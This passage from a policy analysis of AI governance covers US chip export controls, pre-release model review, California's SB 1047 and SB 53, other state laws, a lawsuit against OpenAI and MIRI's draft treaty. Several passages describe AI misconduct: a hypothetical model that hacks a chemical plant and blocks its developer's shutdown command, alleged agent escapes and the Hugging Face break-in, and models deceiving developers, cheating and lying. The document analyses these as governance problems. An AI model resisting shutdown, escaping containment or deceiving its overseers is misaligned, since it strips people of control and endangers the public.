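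The bureau has always cited American leadership, because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 treats leadership in science and technology as a matter of national security. But it has drawn different conclusions from that goal. In 2023 it used leadership as a reason to keep the controls narrow, so that American firms would not lose too much trade, and in 2026 as a reason to allow sales of better chips to China. Supporters of such sales usually argue that they fund American research and keep Chinese customers dependent on American technology, while opponents usually argue that the chips are used to train Chinese models. The goal of leadership does little to constrain officials if it can justify both selling and refusing to sell.

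The latest rule, in force since 19 November 2026, tightens the controls again. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), it is meant to ensure that existing restrictions "cannot be circumvented through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries". "Super intelligence" in the title means AI in general.

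### What triggers a licence and what would end the controls

| Rule | Main change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips, or computers containing them, to China, and officials presume that they will refuse |
| October 2023 | The requirement applies worldwide if the buyer has its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo |
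| January 2025 | Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips, or the weights of the most advanced closed models, to any country (never enforced) |
| January 2026 | Officials review sales of H200-class chips to China case by case |
| November 2026 | Exporters need a licence for chips if they know that a data centre will use them to supply a lot of computing power to companies from China or another embargoed country |

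The January 2026 rule sets several conditions on chip sales to China. An independent American laboratory must test the chips, and the exporter must certify that the sales will not delay orders from American customers. Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of its shipments to customers in the United States. If American customers buy a million H200s, for example, Chinese customers may buy up to 500,000.

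The November rule deals with rented computing power. The bureau had decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that renting out computing power was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore train a model on chips in Malaysia that it could not have imported.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if the data centre will provide the companies concerned with more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. An H200 has a TPP of about 15,800, so roughly 760 reach the threshold. Data centres that work together as one system count as one,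 which makes it harder to avoid the rule by splitting a cluster. Data centres that already provided this much computing power must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027 or face export restrictions.

The trigger depends mainly on the customer's headquarters and the amount of computing power, so a Chinese company training a medical model can trigger the rule just as a weapons laboratory would. The rule has an exception for commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest videos or products. It also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because the bureau fears that buyers there will pass them on to China.

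None of these rules sets a condition that China could meet to have the controls lifted. In 2022 the bureau promised to replace its own controls if an international export control group adopted similar ones, but this would only change who imposes the restriction. Trade bargaining, however, has loosened related controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) suspended a rule that extended restrictions on listed companies to their affiliates. As its part of the deal, China was to license exports of rare earths and other minerals, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One-Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025). Access to minerals has nothing to do with how the Chinese army uses AI, so a deal like this gives Beijing reason to doubt that the controls are only about weapons.

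### Do the controls slow Chinese laboratories?

Nobody can observe how Chinese laboratories would have done without the controls, but some indirect evidence suggests a real effect. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese laboratory, had delayed a model after failing to train it on chips from the Chinese company Huawei, and had returned to Nvidia's. Moonshot, another Chinese laboratory, expects the interval between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot would benefit if the rule were withdrawn, but its forecast also implies that the earlier controls left it with much of the computing power it needed.

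Companies found ways round the controls. According to its December 2024 technical report, DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, which Nvidia had designed to stay within the 2022 limits. Officials restricted the H800 in 2023, but laboratories kept the chips they had. Quartz (2026) reports that Chinese companies may also have bought advanced Nvidia chips without the required licences through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. In May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters that such sales needed licences, but let existing data centres keep using their chips until further notice.

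The controls therefore probably slow Chinese laboratories when companies cannot evade them, but until recently companies often could. The November rule will be a better test, and its effect on new models may take a year or more to appear.

### Reviewing models before release

The US government's arrangement for reviewing models comes from an executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Two months earlier, Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of software vulnerabilities and could work out how to exploit them (SiliconANGLE, 2026). According to the order, such abilities "introduce new national security considerations" (quoted in DLA Piper, 2026).

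The review has three stages. First, agencies led by the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, develop a classified test of a model's hacking abilities. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026) gives the deadline for this test as 1 August. Developers can then ask whether a model is a "covered frontier model", which the NSA's director decides with other officials, according to eWeek's *Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking to Vet Powerful AI Models*. If it is, the company can give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive it. The company and the government jointly choose these partners, whose early access is meant to help protect critical infrastructure.

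Pompilio (2026) notes in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* that the order is nearly identical to a draft Politico published in May. The main change was to how long the government has. The draft allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

The scheme is voluntary. A clause quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* rules out reading it as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance. But Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls it a framework "with mandatory implications". AI companies could find it hard to refuse because the government is a large customer and helps choose who gets early access to their most capable models.

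The Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group that favours market-led development, opposes letting national security agencies review communication and information technologies in advance. It argues that security claims tend to favour the state over individual freedom, citing encryption as an example. The US government classified encryption as a weapon in the 1970s and tried for decades to keep strong versions from civilians so that it could continue its surveillance. The dispute was partly about speech, because researchers who published encryption code could break export law. In 1999 a panel of federal judges held in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* that licensing the export of such code was an unconstitutional restraint on speech. The court later withdrew the decision for a rehearing that never took place.

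The comparison with encryption is imperfect, because the 2026 order does not let the NSA forbid a release. The objection is stronger on secrecy. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the White House finalised the framework in August but did not publish it, and *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reports that many details are confidential. Outside researchers therefore cannot criticise a classified test in the way that anyone can criticise the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for being too low or too crude.

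The reviewers' independence is also in doubt. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that the White House asked staff at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre to report informally to one of its own offices. A government that can see models early and keep the review criteria secret could favour some companies over others, and the public would struggle to find out.

Export controls and model review give these answers to the five questions.

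| | Chip controls | Model review |
|---|---|---|
| Harm feared | China gains better weapons, surveillance and a military lead | Attackers use AI to break into American computer systems |
| Cause | The Chinese state and companies that may help it | Models with advanced hacking abilities and the people who misuse them |
| Protected | The United States and its allies | The US government and operators of critical infrastructure |
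| Restriction and trigger | A licence, depending on the chip, the destination and the customer | Up to 30 days of voluntary government access, above a classified threshold |
| End | No condition that China can meet | The review period for that model runs out |

Both measures also fail to cover a model that is poor at hacking but pursues aims nobody intended. Such a model would fall below the review's threshold, and the chip rules do not stop an American company from building it.

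### Why national security works against a worldwide slowdown

Supporters of the alignment rationale often want every country to slow down, because a model that escapes control could harm everyone wherever its developers built it. The national security rationale makes this harder to achieve:

1. The US government fears that China will gain military power from advanced AI.
2. It restricts China's access to chips and encourages American companies to move quickly, since both measures widen the American lead.
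3. China concludes that the United States wants to keep it behind, and has more reason to develop its own chips and models.
4. A worldwide slowdown would require the United States to risk part of its lead and China to accept staying behind for longer. Each would also have to let the other check its data centres.
5. Neither trusts the other enough to agree, partly because of the measures in the second step and the response in the third.

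This conflict became public in September 2026, when several heads of American AI companies called for slower development. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who supports export controls, made the call in an essay where he also warned that a Chinese lead would be gravely dangerous. TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* reports that Beijing dismissed the calls as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook". The charge was partly fair, because an appeal that treats China as the main danger is unlikely to persuade China to join in. Trump refused to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI, wins" and that the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way.

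The Internet Governance Project doubts that any global pause would work. Every government and company would have to comply, though each could gain by breaking the agreement. States would have to open their best hardware and software to foreign inspectors, and they could not force a large state to stop cheating. This is a strong argument against a complete halt that depends on trust, but a weaker one against an agreement to limit only the largest training runs, which need big data centres that are easier to find and count.

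Defenders of export controls reply that a lead gives American laboratories time to be cautious. If they are six months ahead and pause for six months to work on safety, China catches up. If controls make Chinese laboratories take twice as long to cover the same ground, the lead grows to 12 months, and the Americans can take the same pause and still be six months ahead, without any agreement with China.

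The calculation holds only if China cannot steal or copy what American laboratories have already built. It also assumes that someone will use the American lead to slow down, which Trump has refused to do. A company that pauses may lose customers to an American competitor, however far behind China is. Any pause would also have to end when the lead runs out, even if researchers have not solved the alignment problem. Export controls can give safety researchers only a few extra months, and they make a longer joint pause harder to negotiate.

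### What the two governments have agreed

The US nonetheless announced a dialogue with China on AI in September 2026, along with a channel for reporting AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel is a modest step that the two rivals can take without revealing how capable their models are. If an AI system from one country attacks a network in the other, the channel could help officials learn that nobody ordered the attack.

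Trump and Xi Jinping, China's president, discussed AI in Shenzhen in November, the same month the US tightened its chip rules. Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed some "joint guardrails" were necessary, while in China's account the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks contained this agreement.

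So far, both governments agree on the control rationale in its first sense, that people should be able to direct or stop AI. They can accept this principle without giving up any chips or models. It leaves open which people should have control, and the two political systems differ greatly on that question.

### Showing restraint and threatening sabotage

If one country pulls far ahead in AI, its rival may fear for its survival. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines what the United States could do about this fear. Some writers believe that powerful AI could give a country a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning the ability to get its way in every important matter indefinitely. Patell and Guest consider it unclear whether this is possible, but a rival that believed it was possible might attack first, even at the risk of nuclear war. Private projects can cause the same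 alarm. Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, as a sign of American state power.

Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could show that it would not use AI to threaten another country's survival, even if it could. The difficulty is to make such a promise believable. One method is to "tie hands", by making a public promise that would be costly to break. Let *G* be what an aggressive government would gain from dominating its rival, and *K* what it would lose by breaking its word. The promise is reassuring only if

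*K* > *G*

Otherwise an aggressive government could make the same promise and break it once it had the advantage. Powerful AI makes this condition hard to meet, because *G* could be enormous and a dominant country needs a good reputation less. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. They also describe a type shift problem, in which even a sincere government may be replaced, or may change its mind once it holds such power.

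A second method is a "foreclosure guarantee", an action that would make domination difficult or impossible even if a later government wanted it. This would be more convincing, but the most effective versions may depend on technology that does not yet exist. In the meantime, Patell and Guest propose measures such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that specify how AI models should behave, and changing the government's rules for its own use of AI.

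Restraint is easier if the rival doubts that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that the United States would use it to destroy the rival's independence. Suppose the rival puts the chance of the first at 50%, the second at 50% if the first is true, and the third at 40% if both are. The overall risk is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 10%. If the rival would attack at any risk above 8%, the United States only needs to lower the last estimate to 30%, which brings the overall risk down to 7.5%, so partial reassurance could prevent a war. It would not make AI safer, since a country could show restraint towards its rivals and still race to build a system that nobody can control.

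Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed deterrence instead in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They call the situation mutual assured AI malfunction and compare it to nuclear deterrence. If a state made a bid for AI dominance and its rivals judged that it was too close to succeeding, they would sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and if necessary with strikes on data centres. The threat would restrict AI without a law or treaty. Hendrycks and a co-author, Khoja, have argued that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them".

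An advantage of deterrence is that it does not rely on promises. But judging a laboratory's progress through spying is harder than counting missile silos by satellite, partly because much of that progress comes from better software. A state could attack an ordinary data centre by mistake, or miss the project it meant to stop. The threat of attack also gives each side a reason to hide its work, which would make it harder to check compliance with any later agreement to slow down.

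### A single government project

If AGI could determine which state dominates, a government may want to build it first and under its own direction. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) examines how to make such a project less dangerous but takes no position on whether the government should start one.

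The project could severely restrict American companies. Under the Defense Production Act, the president can compel companies to accept contracts necessary for national defence and can direct the distribution of essential supplies. If the government took enough computing power for its own project, no private company could train a frontier model, even though no law would forbid it. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that it is disputed whether such measures are feasible, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

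Centralisation could improve safety in some ways. With no American competitors, the project could pause without losing customers. It could also protect its models better, since a RAND report cited by Hastings-Woodhouse found that companies may need government help to stop determined states from stealing model weights. She proposes a board of technical experts legally able to block the training of new models, emergency pauses that staff as well as leaders can start, and protection for whistleblowers. Warnings could travel through a system like CRITIC, which American intelligence agencies set up in 1959 for urgent threats. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

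The project would conflict with the second sense of the control rationale, that no small group should command AGI alone. Journalists, courts and rival companies can limit what any one developer does. A secret government project would weaken all of these checks and give its AGI to an institution that already controls an army and a police force. Hastings-Woodhouse includes "internal power grabs" among the emergencies the project should plan for. Her board would help, but its members would be experts in AI risk, whose training does not qualify them to decide how much power a president should have. Congress could add members to represent the public, though they would have to work largely in secret.

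China might also see such a project as a bid for dominance, which Patell and Guest fear could lead to a preventive attack. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the project's leaders to plan how to use an advantage from AGI without violence or taking away other countries' sovereignty. She concedes that this may be impossible, in which case the project should put diplomacy first. American leaders would then need China's cooperation after years of competing with it.

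## California's frontier AI laws and their definition of catastrophe

Congress has passed no law on the safety of frontier models, so the first American rules came from the states. In 2024 California's legislature passed Senate Bill (SB) 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. Exactly a year later he signed a milder law, SB 53. Both were written to prevent catastrophes, and SB 53 defines the term precisely enough to show which harms legislators feared and which they left out.

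### The vetoed bill

California's SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, would have covered models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and cost more than $100 million. Before training began, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down fully. The developer would also have had to take reasonable care to avoid "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a weapon or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. The state attorney general could have held developers liable if models they directly controlled caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon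 Valley* (2024).

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. But he thought a threshold based on cost and computing power would miss smaller, specialised models that might be just as dangerous, and so give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, and set strict standards for even the most basic functions of a large model. He wanted rules based on evidence of how AI was developing, and did not want to hold back innovation in a state with 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

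SB 53 does little to address the first two objections. It keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and reserves most of its duties for companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so it still doesn't cover small, specialised models. The main change is that the companies it covers have much lighter obligations. Newsom's concerns about evidence and innovation therefore probably mattered more than his complaint about the threshold.

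### From liability to disclosure

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, written by experts whom Newsom convened after the veto, recommended transparency, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. The AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* describes SB 53 as an attempt to turn this advice into law and calls the bill a "weaker sequel" to SB 1047. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reports that legislators gave up provisions on safety and liability after the technology industry lobbied them.

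| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Main duties | Safety protocol, shutdown capability and reasonable care | Publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report with each new model |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban on release |
| Outside checks | A yearly independent audit | The developer describes how it uses outside assessors |
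| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Maximum penalty | For violations that cause harm, 10% of the cost of the training compute, then 30% for repeats | $1 million per violation |

SB 1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million, so its maximum penalty for a first harmful violation would have been at least $10 million. The maximum penalty under SB 53 is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that can incur it.

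SB 53 covers models that a company keeps for its own use, which the EU's AI Act may not cover. Large developers must explain how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also send summaries of their risk assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. The law exempts these summaries from public records requests.

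### What counts as a catastrophe

The definition of catastrophic risk is in section 22757.11(c) of the State of California's *California SB 53* (2025). It requires a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two results: death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does at least one of three things:

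1. It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
2. With no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
3. It evades the control of its developer or user.

The definition's opening words are precautionary because a risk can qualify before anyone is hurt. They cover developing, storing and using a model as well as releasing it.

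The thresholds for deaths and damage limit the law to disasters and do not reflect any of the four rationales. They exclude most violations of rights. A model that wrongly denied housing to 100,000 people would not meet either threshold. A model that stole $2 million in each of 1,000 unrelated incidents would not meet them either, although the total would be $2 billion. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

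The weapons clause is closest to the national security rationale, because the danger comes from people who would use AI to attack the public. It does not cover information available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. The law also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, so if the armed forces lawfully used a frontier model to kill more than 50 people, this would not count as a catastrophic risk. Like the EU, California does not restrict what a state does in the name of security.

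The clause on unsupervised conduct mostly reflects the control rationale, though the crimes it lists also violate people's rights to life, safety and property. It applies whether the model misunderstood its task or followed a criminal's instructions. But it does not cover a cyberattack that a hacker closely supervises, which could do as much damage. It may also be hard to apply, because murder and theft require a particular state of mind and the law does not explain how a court should look for one in a model.

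The clause on evading control reflects the control rationale in its first sense, human control over AI, but does not specify who should hold that control. The definition does not mention alignment, although having the wrong aims is an obvious reason a model might evade control. The law comes closest to alignment in its list of "critical safety incidents", which developers must report. One such incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Developers must report such deception even if it has not hurt anyone.

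One event can fall under all three clauses. Suppose an extremist group asks a frontier model to help it release toxic gas from a chemical plant as a weapon. The model works out how and breaks into the plant's network while nobody is supervising it. The developer notices and tries to shut the model down, but it blocks the command and opens the valves. The gas seriously injures 80 people.

| Clause | Rationale | What brings the event under it | What would take the event out |
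|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | National security | The model gives expert advice on releasing the gas | The same advice is already public |
| Unsupervised conduct | Control, with some protection of rights | The model attacks the network unattended | A member of the group approves every step |
| Evading control | Control | The model blocks the developer's shutdown command | The model had escaped nobody's control |

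If the gas had injured only 50 people and done less than $1 billion in damage, the event would not meet the definition. The clauses also suggest different remedies. Screening users might have stopped the group, continuous supervision might have caught the break-in, and a reliable off switch would have kept the valves closed. SB 53 requires none of these measures, but it does require developers to describe their precautions and follow them once published.

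### Colorado's law on discrimination

Colorado's AI Act, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, was meant to protect consumers from discrimination. It covered AI that was a substantial factor in decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans, insurance and health care. Developers and users had to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination", meaning unlawful treatment or effects that disadvantage a legally protected group. A person refused a loan, for example, could ask for the reasons, correct errors in the data and appeal, to a human if possible.

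The Act never took effect. Legislators postponed it from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law, SB 26-189, which applies from 1 January 2027. The new law keeps the requirements for notices, explanations and human review but drops the general duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination.

| | SB 53 | Colorado's 2024 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Harm feared | Mass death or injury, or enormous property damage | Discrimination in important decisions |
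| Cause | Frontier models, and people who misuse them | Companies that build or use biased systems |
| Protected | The public | Consumers who are subject to the decisions |
| Restriction and trigger | Disclosure and incident reports, above 10²⁶ operations | Reasonable care, assessments and appeals, depending on the decision |
| End | None, though federal law can override it | None in the Act itself, but legislators replaced it |

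The two laws hardly overlap. SB 53 would not apply to a small hiring model even if its use violated Colorado's Act thousands of times, and using a frontier model to help build a weapon would not violate Colorado's Act.

### New York and the federal attempt to override state laws

According to Ziosi's *Trust but Verify* (2026), New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is much closer to SB 53, which also inspired a similar framework in Illinois. RAISE applies only to large developers of frontier models (MultiState, *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*). The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, as SB 1047 would have done. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators brought it closer to California's law, and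 they removed the ban. Unlike SB 53, RAISE gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, sets up an oversight office in the state's financial regulator, and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

President Trump wants a single, light national framework instead. In Executive Order 14365, signed in December 2025, he argued that 50 sets of state rules burden companies, especially start-ups, and that some states regulate activity outside their borders. He also objected that some laws push developers to build ideological bias into their models. His example was Colorado's Act, which he said might force models to give false answers to avoid unequal effects on different groups. He linked these objections to the race for AI dominance, so here national security is a reason to remove restrictions.

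The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and it threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with burdensome laws. But a president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, and Congress has been reluctant to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on enforcing them from a budget bill. A more recent draft, the Great American AI Act, would override for three years any state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). No member of Congress has formally introduced the draft.

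The complaint about conflicting rules is weaker for frontier models than for AI in general, because New York deliberately followed California. SB 53 also lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting standard that is at least as strict. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that Newsom defended California's role when he signed the law by pointing to the lack of a comprehensive federal framework. The draft federal act would leave a gap if it removed the states' safety rules without equally strong replacements.

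### The suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over incidents including the July break-in at Hugging Face. He relied on the state's laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, which are much older than SB 53. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He alleges that the company removed safeguards during testing, missed signs that its agents had already escaped, and learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face. He also says OpenAI admitted that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

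Barmann (2026) reports in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* that OpenAI called the problem "misalignment" and replied that Bonta had singled the company out for a challenge every major AI laboratory had identified. The two sides disagree about the second of the five questions, what or who causes the harm. OpenAI points to an unsolved scientific problem, while Bonta blames the company's decisions and culture. Both can be right, but the scientific problem is a poor defence, because a company that knows it cannot reliably control its models' goals has more reason to contain them properly. Bonta still has to prove his allegations in court.

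If he succeeds, his lawsuit will restore, under general law, some of the liability that legislators left out of SB 53. But lawsuits usually follow an incident, although an injunction could prevent further attacks. SB 1047 would have imposed its duties earlier, before training began.

### Does disclosure restrain anyone?

Critics of SB 53 object that a company can publish an honest account of a dangerous model and then release it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Whistleblowers may not help much, because SB 53's protections cover only employees whose jobs deal with the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed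 this group. An engineer elsewhere in the company who noticed a problem would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

The break-in at Hugging Face strengthened the objection. It triggered none of SB 53's disclosure or enforcement rules, according to a Politico report cited in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). Under the law, losing control of a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death, injury or catastrophic harm. A California State Assembly analysis shows that amendments had limited some categories of incident to those that result in harm. OpenAI had once opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to extend the law to models still in training or testing.

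Defenders such as Ziosi reply that disclosure produces evidence for later rules, which eases what is in effect the Collingridge dilemma. The law also allows fines against large developers that break their own published frameworks or make materially false statements about them. Public promises can create legal risk under older laws too. Bonta's suit, for example, accuses OpenAI of misleading people about its safeguards.

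This argument defends disclosure well as a first step but poorly as a lasting remedy. Companies write their own frameworks and can loosen them if they publish a justification within 30 days, so a developer that promises little has to do little to comply. The evidence will also be poor if serious near misses go unreported. Ziosi accepts that California needs better information about serious incidents and stronger independent assessment.

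Newsom has since moved back towards the approach he vetoed. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that his September order revived parts of SB 1047. In November his administration recommended that the state set mandatory safety standards, require independent testing throughout a model's development and be able to order an emergency shutdown, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The administration also wants the power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build more capable AI, which then does the same. It warns that people could lose the ability to see and control how AI develops. Legislators would have to turn these recommendations into law.

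## The draft treaty against superintelligence and the argument from alignment

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that works on the risk of human extinction from AI, published a draft treaty that would stop every company and government in the world from building superintelligence. California's SB 53, by contrast, lets a company build and release a dangerous model as long as it describes its precautions honestly. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote the treaty's fifteen articles, published in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, for a coalition led by the United States and China. They concede that neither government is ready to sign, and offer the text as a goal to work towards.

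The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". It presumes that anyone who exceeds the treaty's limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, whatever they say they are doing. This is the strong form of precaution, which puts the burden of proof on the developer.

### The argument in five steps

The case for the treaty runs as follows:

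1. Nobody can reliably make AI pursue the aims its makers intend.
2. Nobody can tell before training what a model will be able to do.
3. Once a dangerous model exists, nobody can be sure of containing it.
4. A superintelligence with the wrong aims could kill everyone, wherever its developers built it.
5. Every country must therefore stop well before anyone could build one.

The claim that alignment is unsolved starts from the fact that developers train models instead of writing their behaviour line by line. Training sets billions or trillions of weights, and nobody can read from them why a model made a choice, or edit them to give it a particular goal. Scher and colleagues point out that users can still trick leading models into giving forbidden answers, and that models sometimes cheat on tasks and lie. If developers cannot solve these easier problems, they are unlikely to solve the harder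 ones in time. These failures are good evidence that present methods are unreliable, but weaker evidence of how long it would take to find better ones.

The treaty limits training compute, which inspectors can estimate in advance, because nobody can predict capabilities. Scher and colleagues would rather limit capabilities directly, and they describe their numbers as guesses. Their uncertainty is a reason to set the limit low, but it also means they cannot know whether the limit is far lower than necessary.

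The treaty concentrates on training because a trained model is hard to contain. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a later MIRI paper, notes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Normal training also leaves copies on many chips, so even a country that deleted every copy could not prove it to a rival. A model that obediently helped terrorists would be just as hard to recall, so this part of the argument does not depend on alignment, which makes it the most secure.

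Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10%, and they call that risk unacceptable. In a break-even calculation, a probability that high would justify a restriction with very large downsides, provided the restriction worked. They acknowledge that the treaty would have large downsides, including lost benefits from AI and the end of America's lead, but they don't estimate how large these would be or how much the treaty would reduce the risk.

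### What the treaty would forbid

The treaty measures chips in H100-equivalents, after an Nvidia chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

| Activity | Free | With approval or monitoring | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Up to 10²² FLOP | 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Above 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Further training of an older model | Up to 10²² FLOP | 10²² to 10²³ FLOP | Above 10²³ FLOP |
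| Keeping AI chips together | Up to 16 H100-equivalents | More than 16, in a declared facility | More than 16 anywhere else |
| Research | Specific uses, such as diagnosing disease | Work that officials class as controlled | Work that officials class as prohibited |

The ban on training would start at a tenth of the compute at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and a hundredth of California's threshold. Training DeepSeek's V3 model, which used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would have been illegal. The treaty's technical body could make exceptions for activities it considers safe, such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles.

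The limits on chips and training work together. According to Scher and colleagues, a hidden cluster of 16 H100s could reach 10²² FLOP, the level at which training must be reported, in about a week, but would take about two years to reach the prohibited level of 10²⁴.

Under the draft treaty, people could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that these models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. That judgement looks much less plausible now, since AI companies have been racing to automate their own research. If current models can do enough of this work, the treaty's members would also have to monitor what people use them for, which is much harder than checking whether anyone is training a new one.

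### Why the treaty also restricts research

A fixed limit on computing power becomes weaker as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. Suppose that 16 H100s is the largest cluster that is safe to leave unmonitored today. Next year a third of that cluster could do the same work, the year after a ninth, and in the third year a twenty-seventh. The safe limit would then be

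16 / 3³ = 16 / 27 ≈ 0.6

of a single H100. It would fall below one whole chip after about two and a half years. Estimates of the rate of progress vary widely, and Barnett gives a range from threefold to sixtyfold a year.

| Yearly improvement | Reduction after three years | Time until one H100 exceeds the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 27-fold | About 2.5 years |
| 10-fold | 1,000-fold | About 14 months |
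| 60-fold | 216,000-fold | About 8 months |

Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute required by a factor of about seven. If such progress continued, inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider wrong even if it were possible.

The treaty therefore tries to stop this progress by restricting research into better ways to train general-purpose models, training spread across many small sites, and faster AI chips. Countries would have to stop anyone from funding, teaching or publishing the prohibited part of this work. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea" but see no other way to make the compute limits last.

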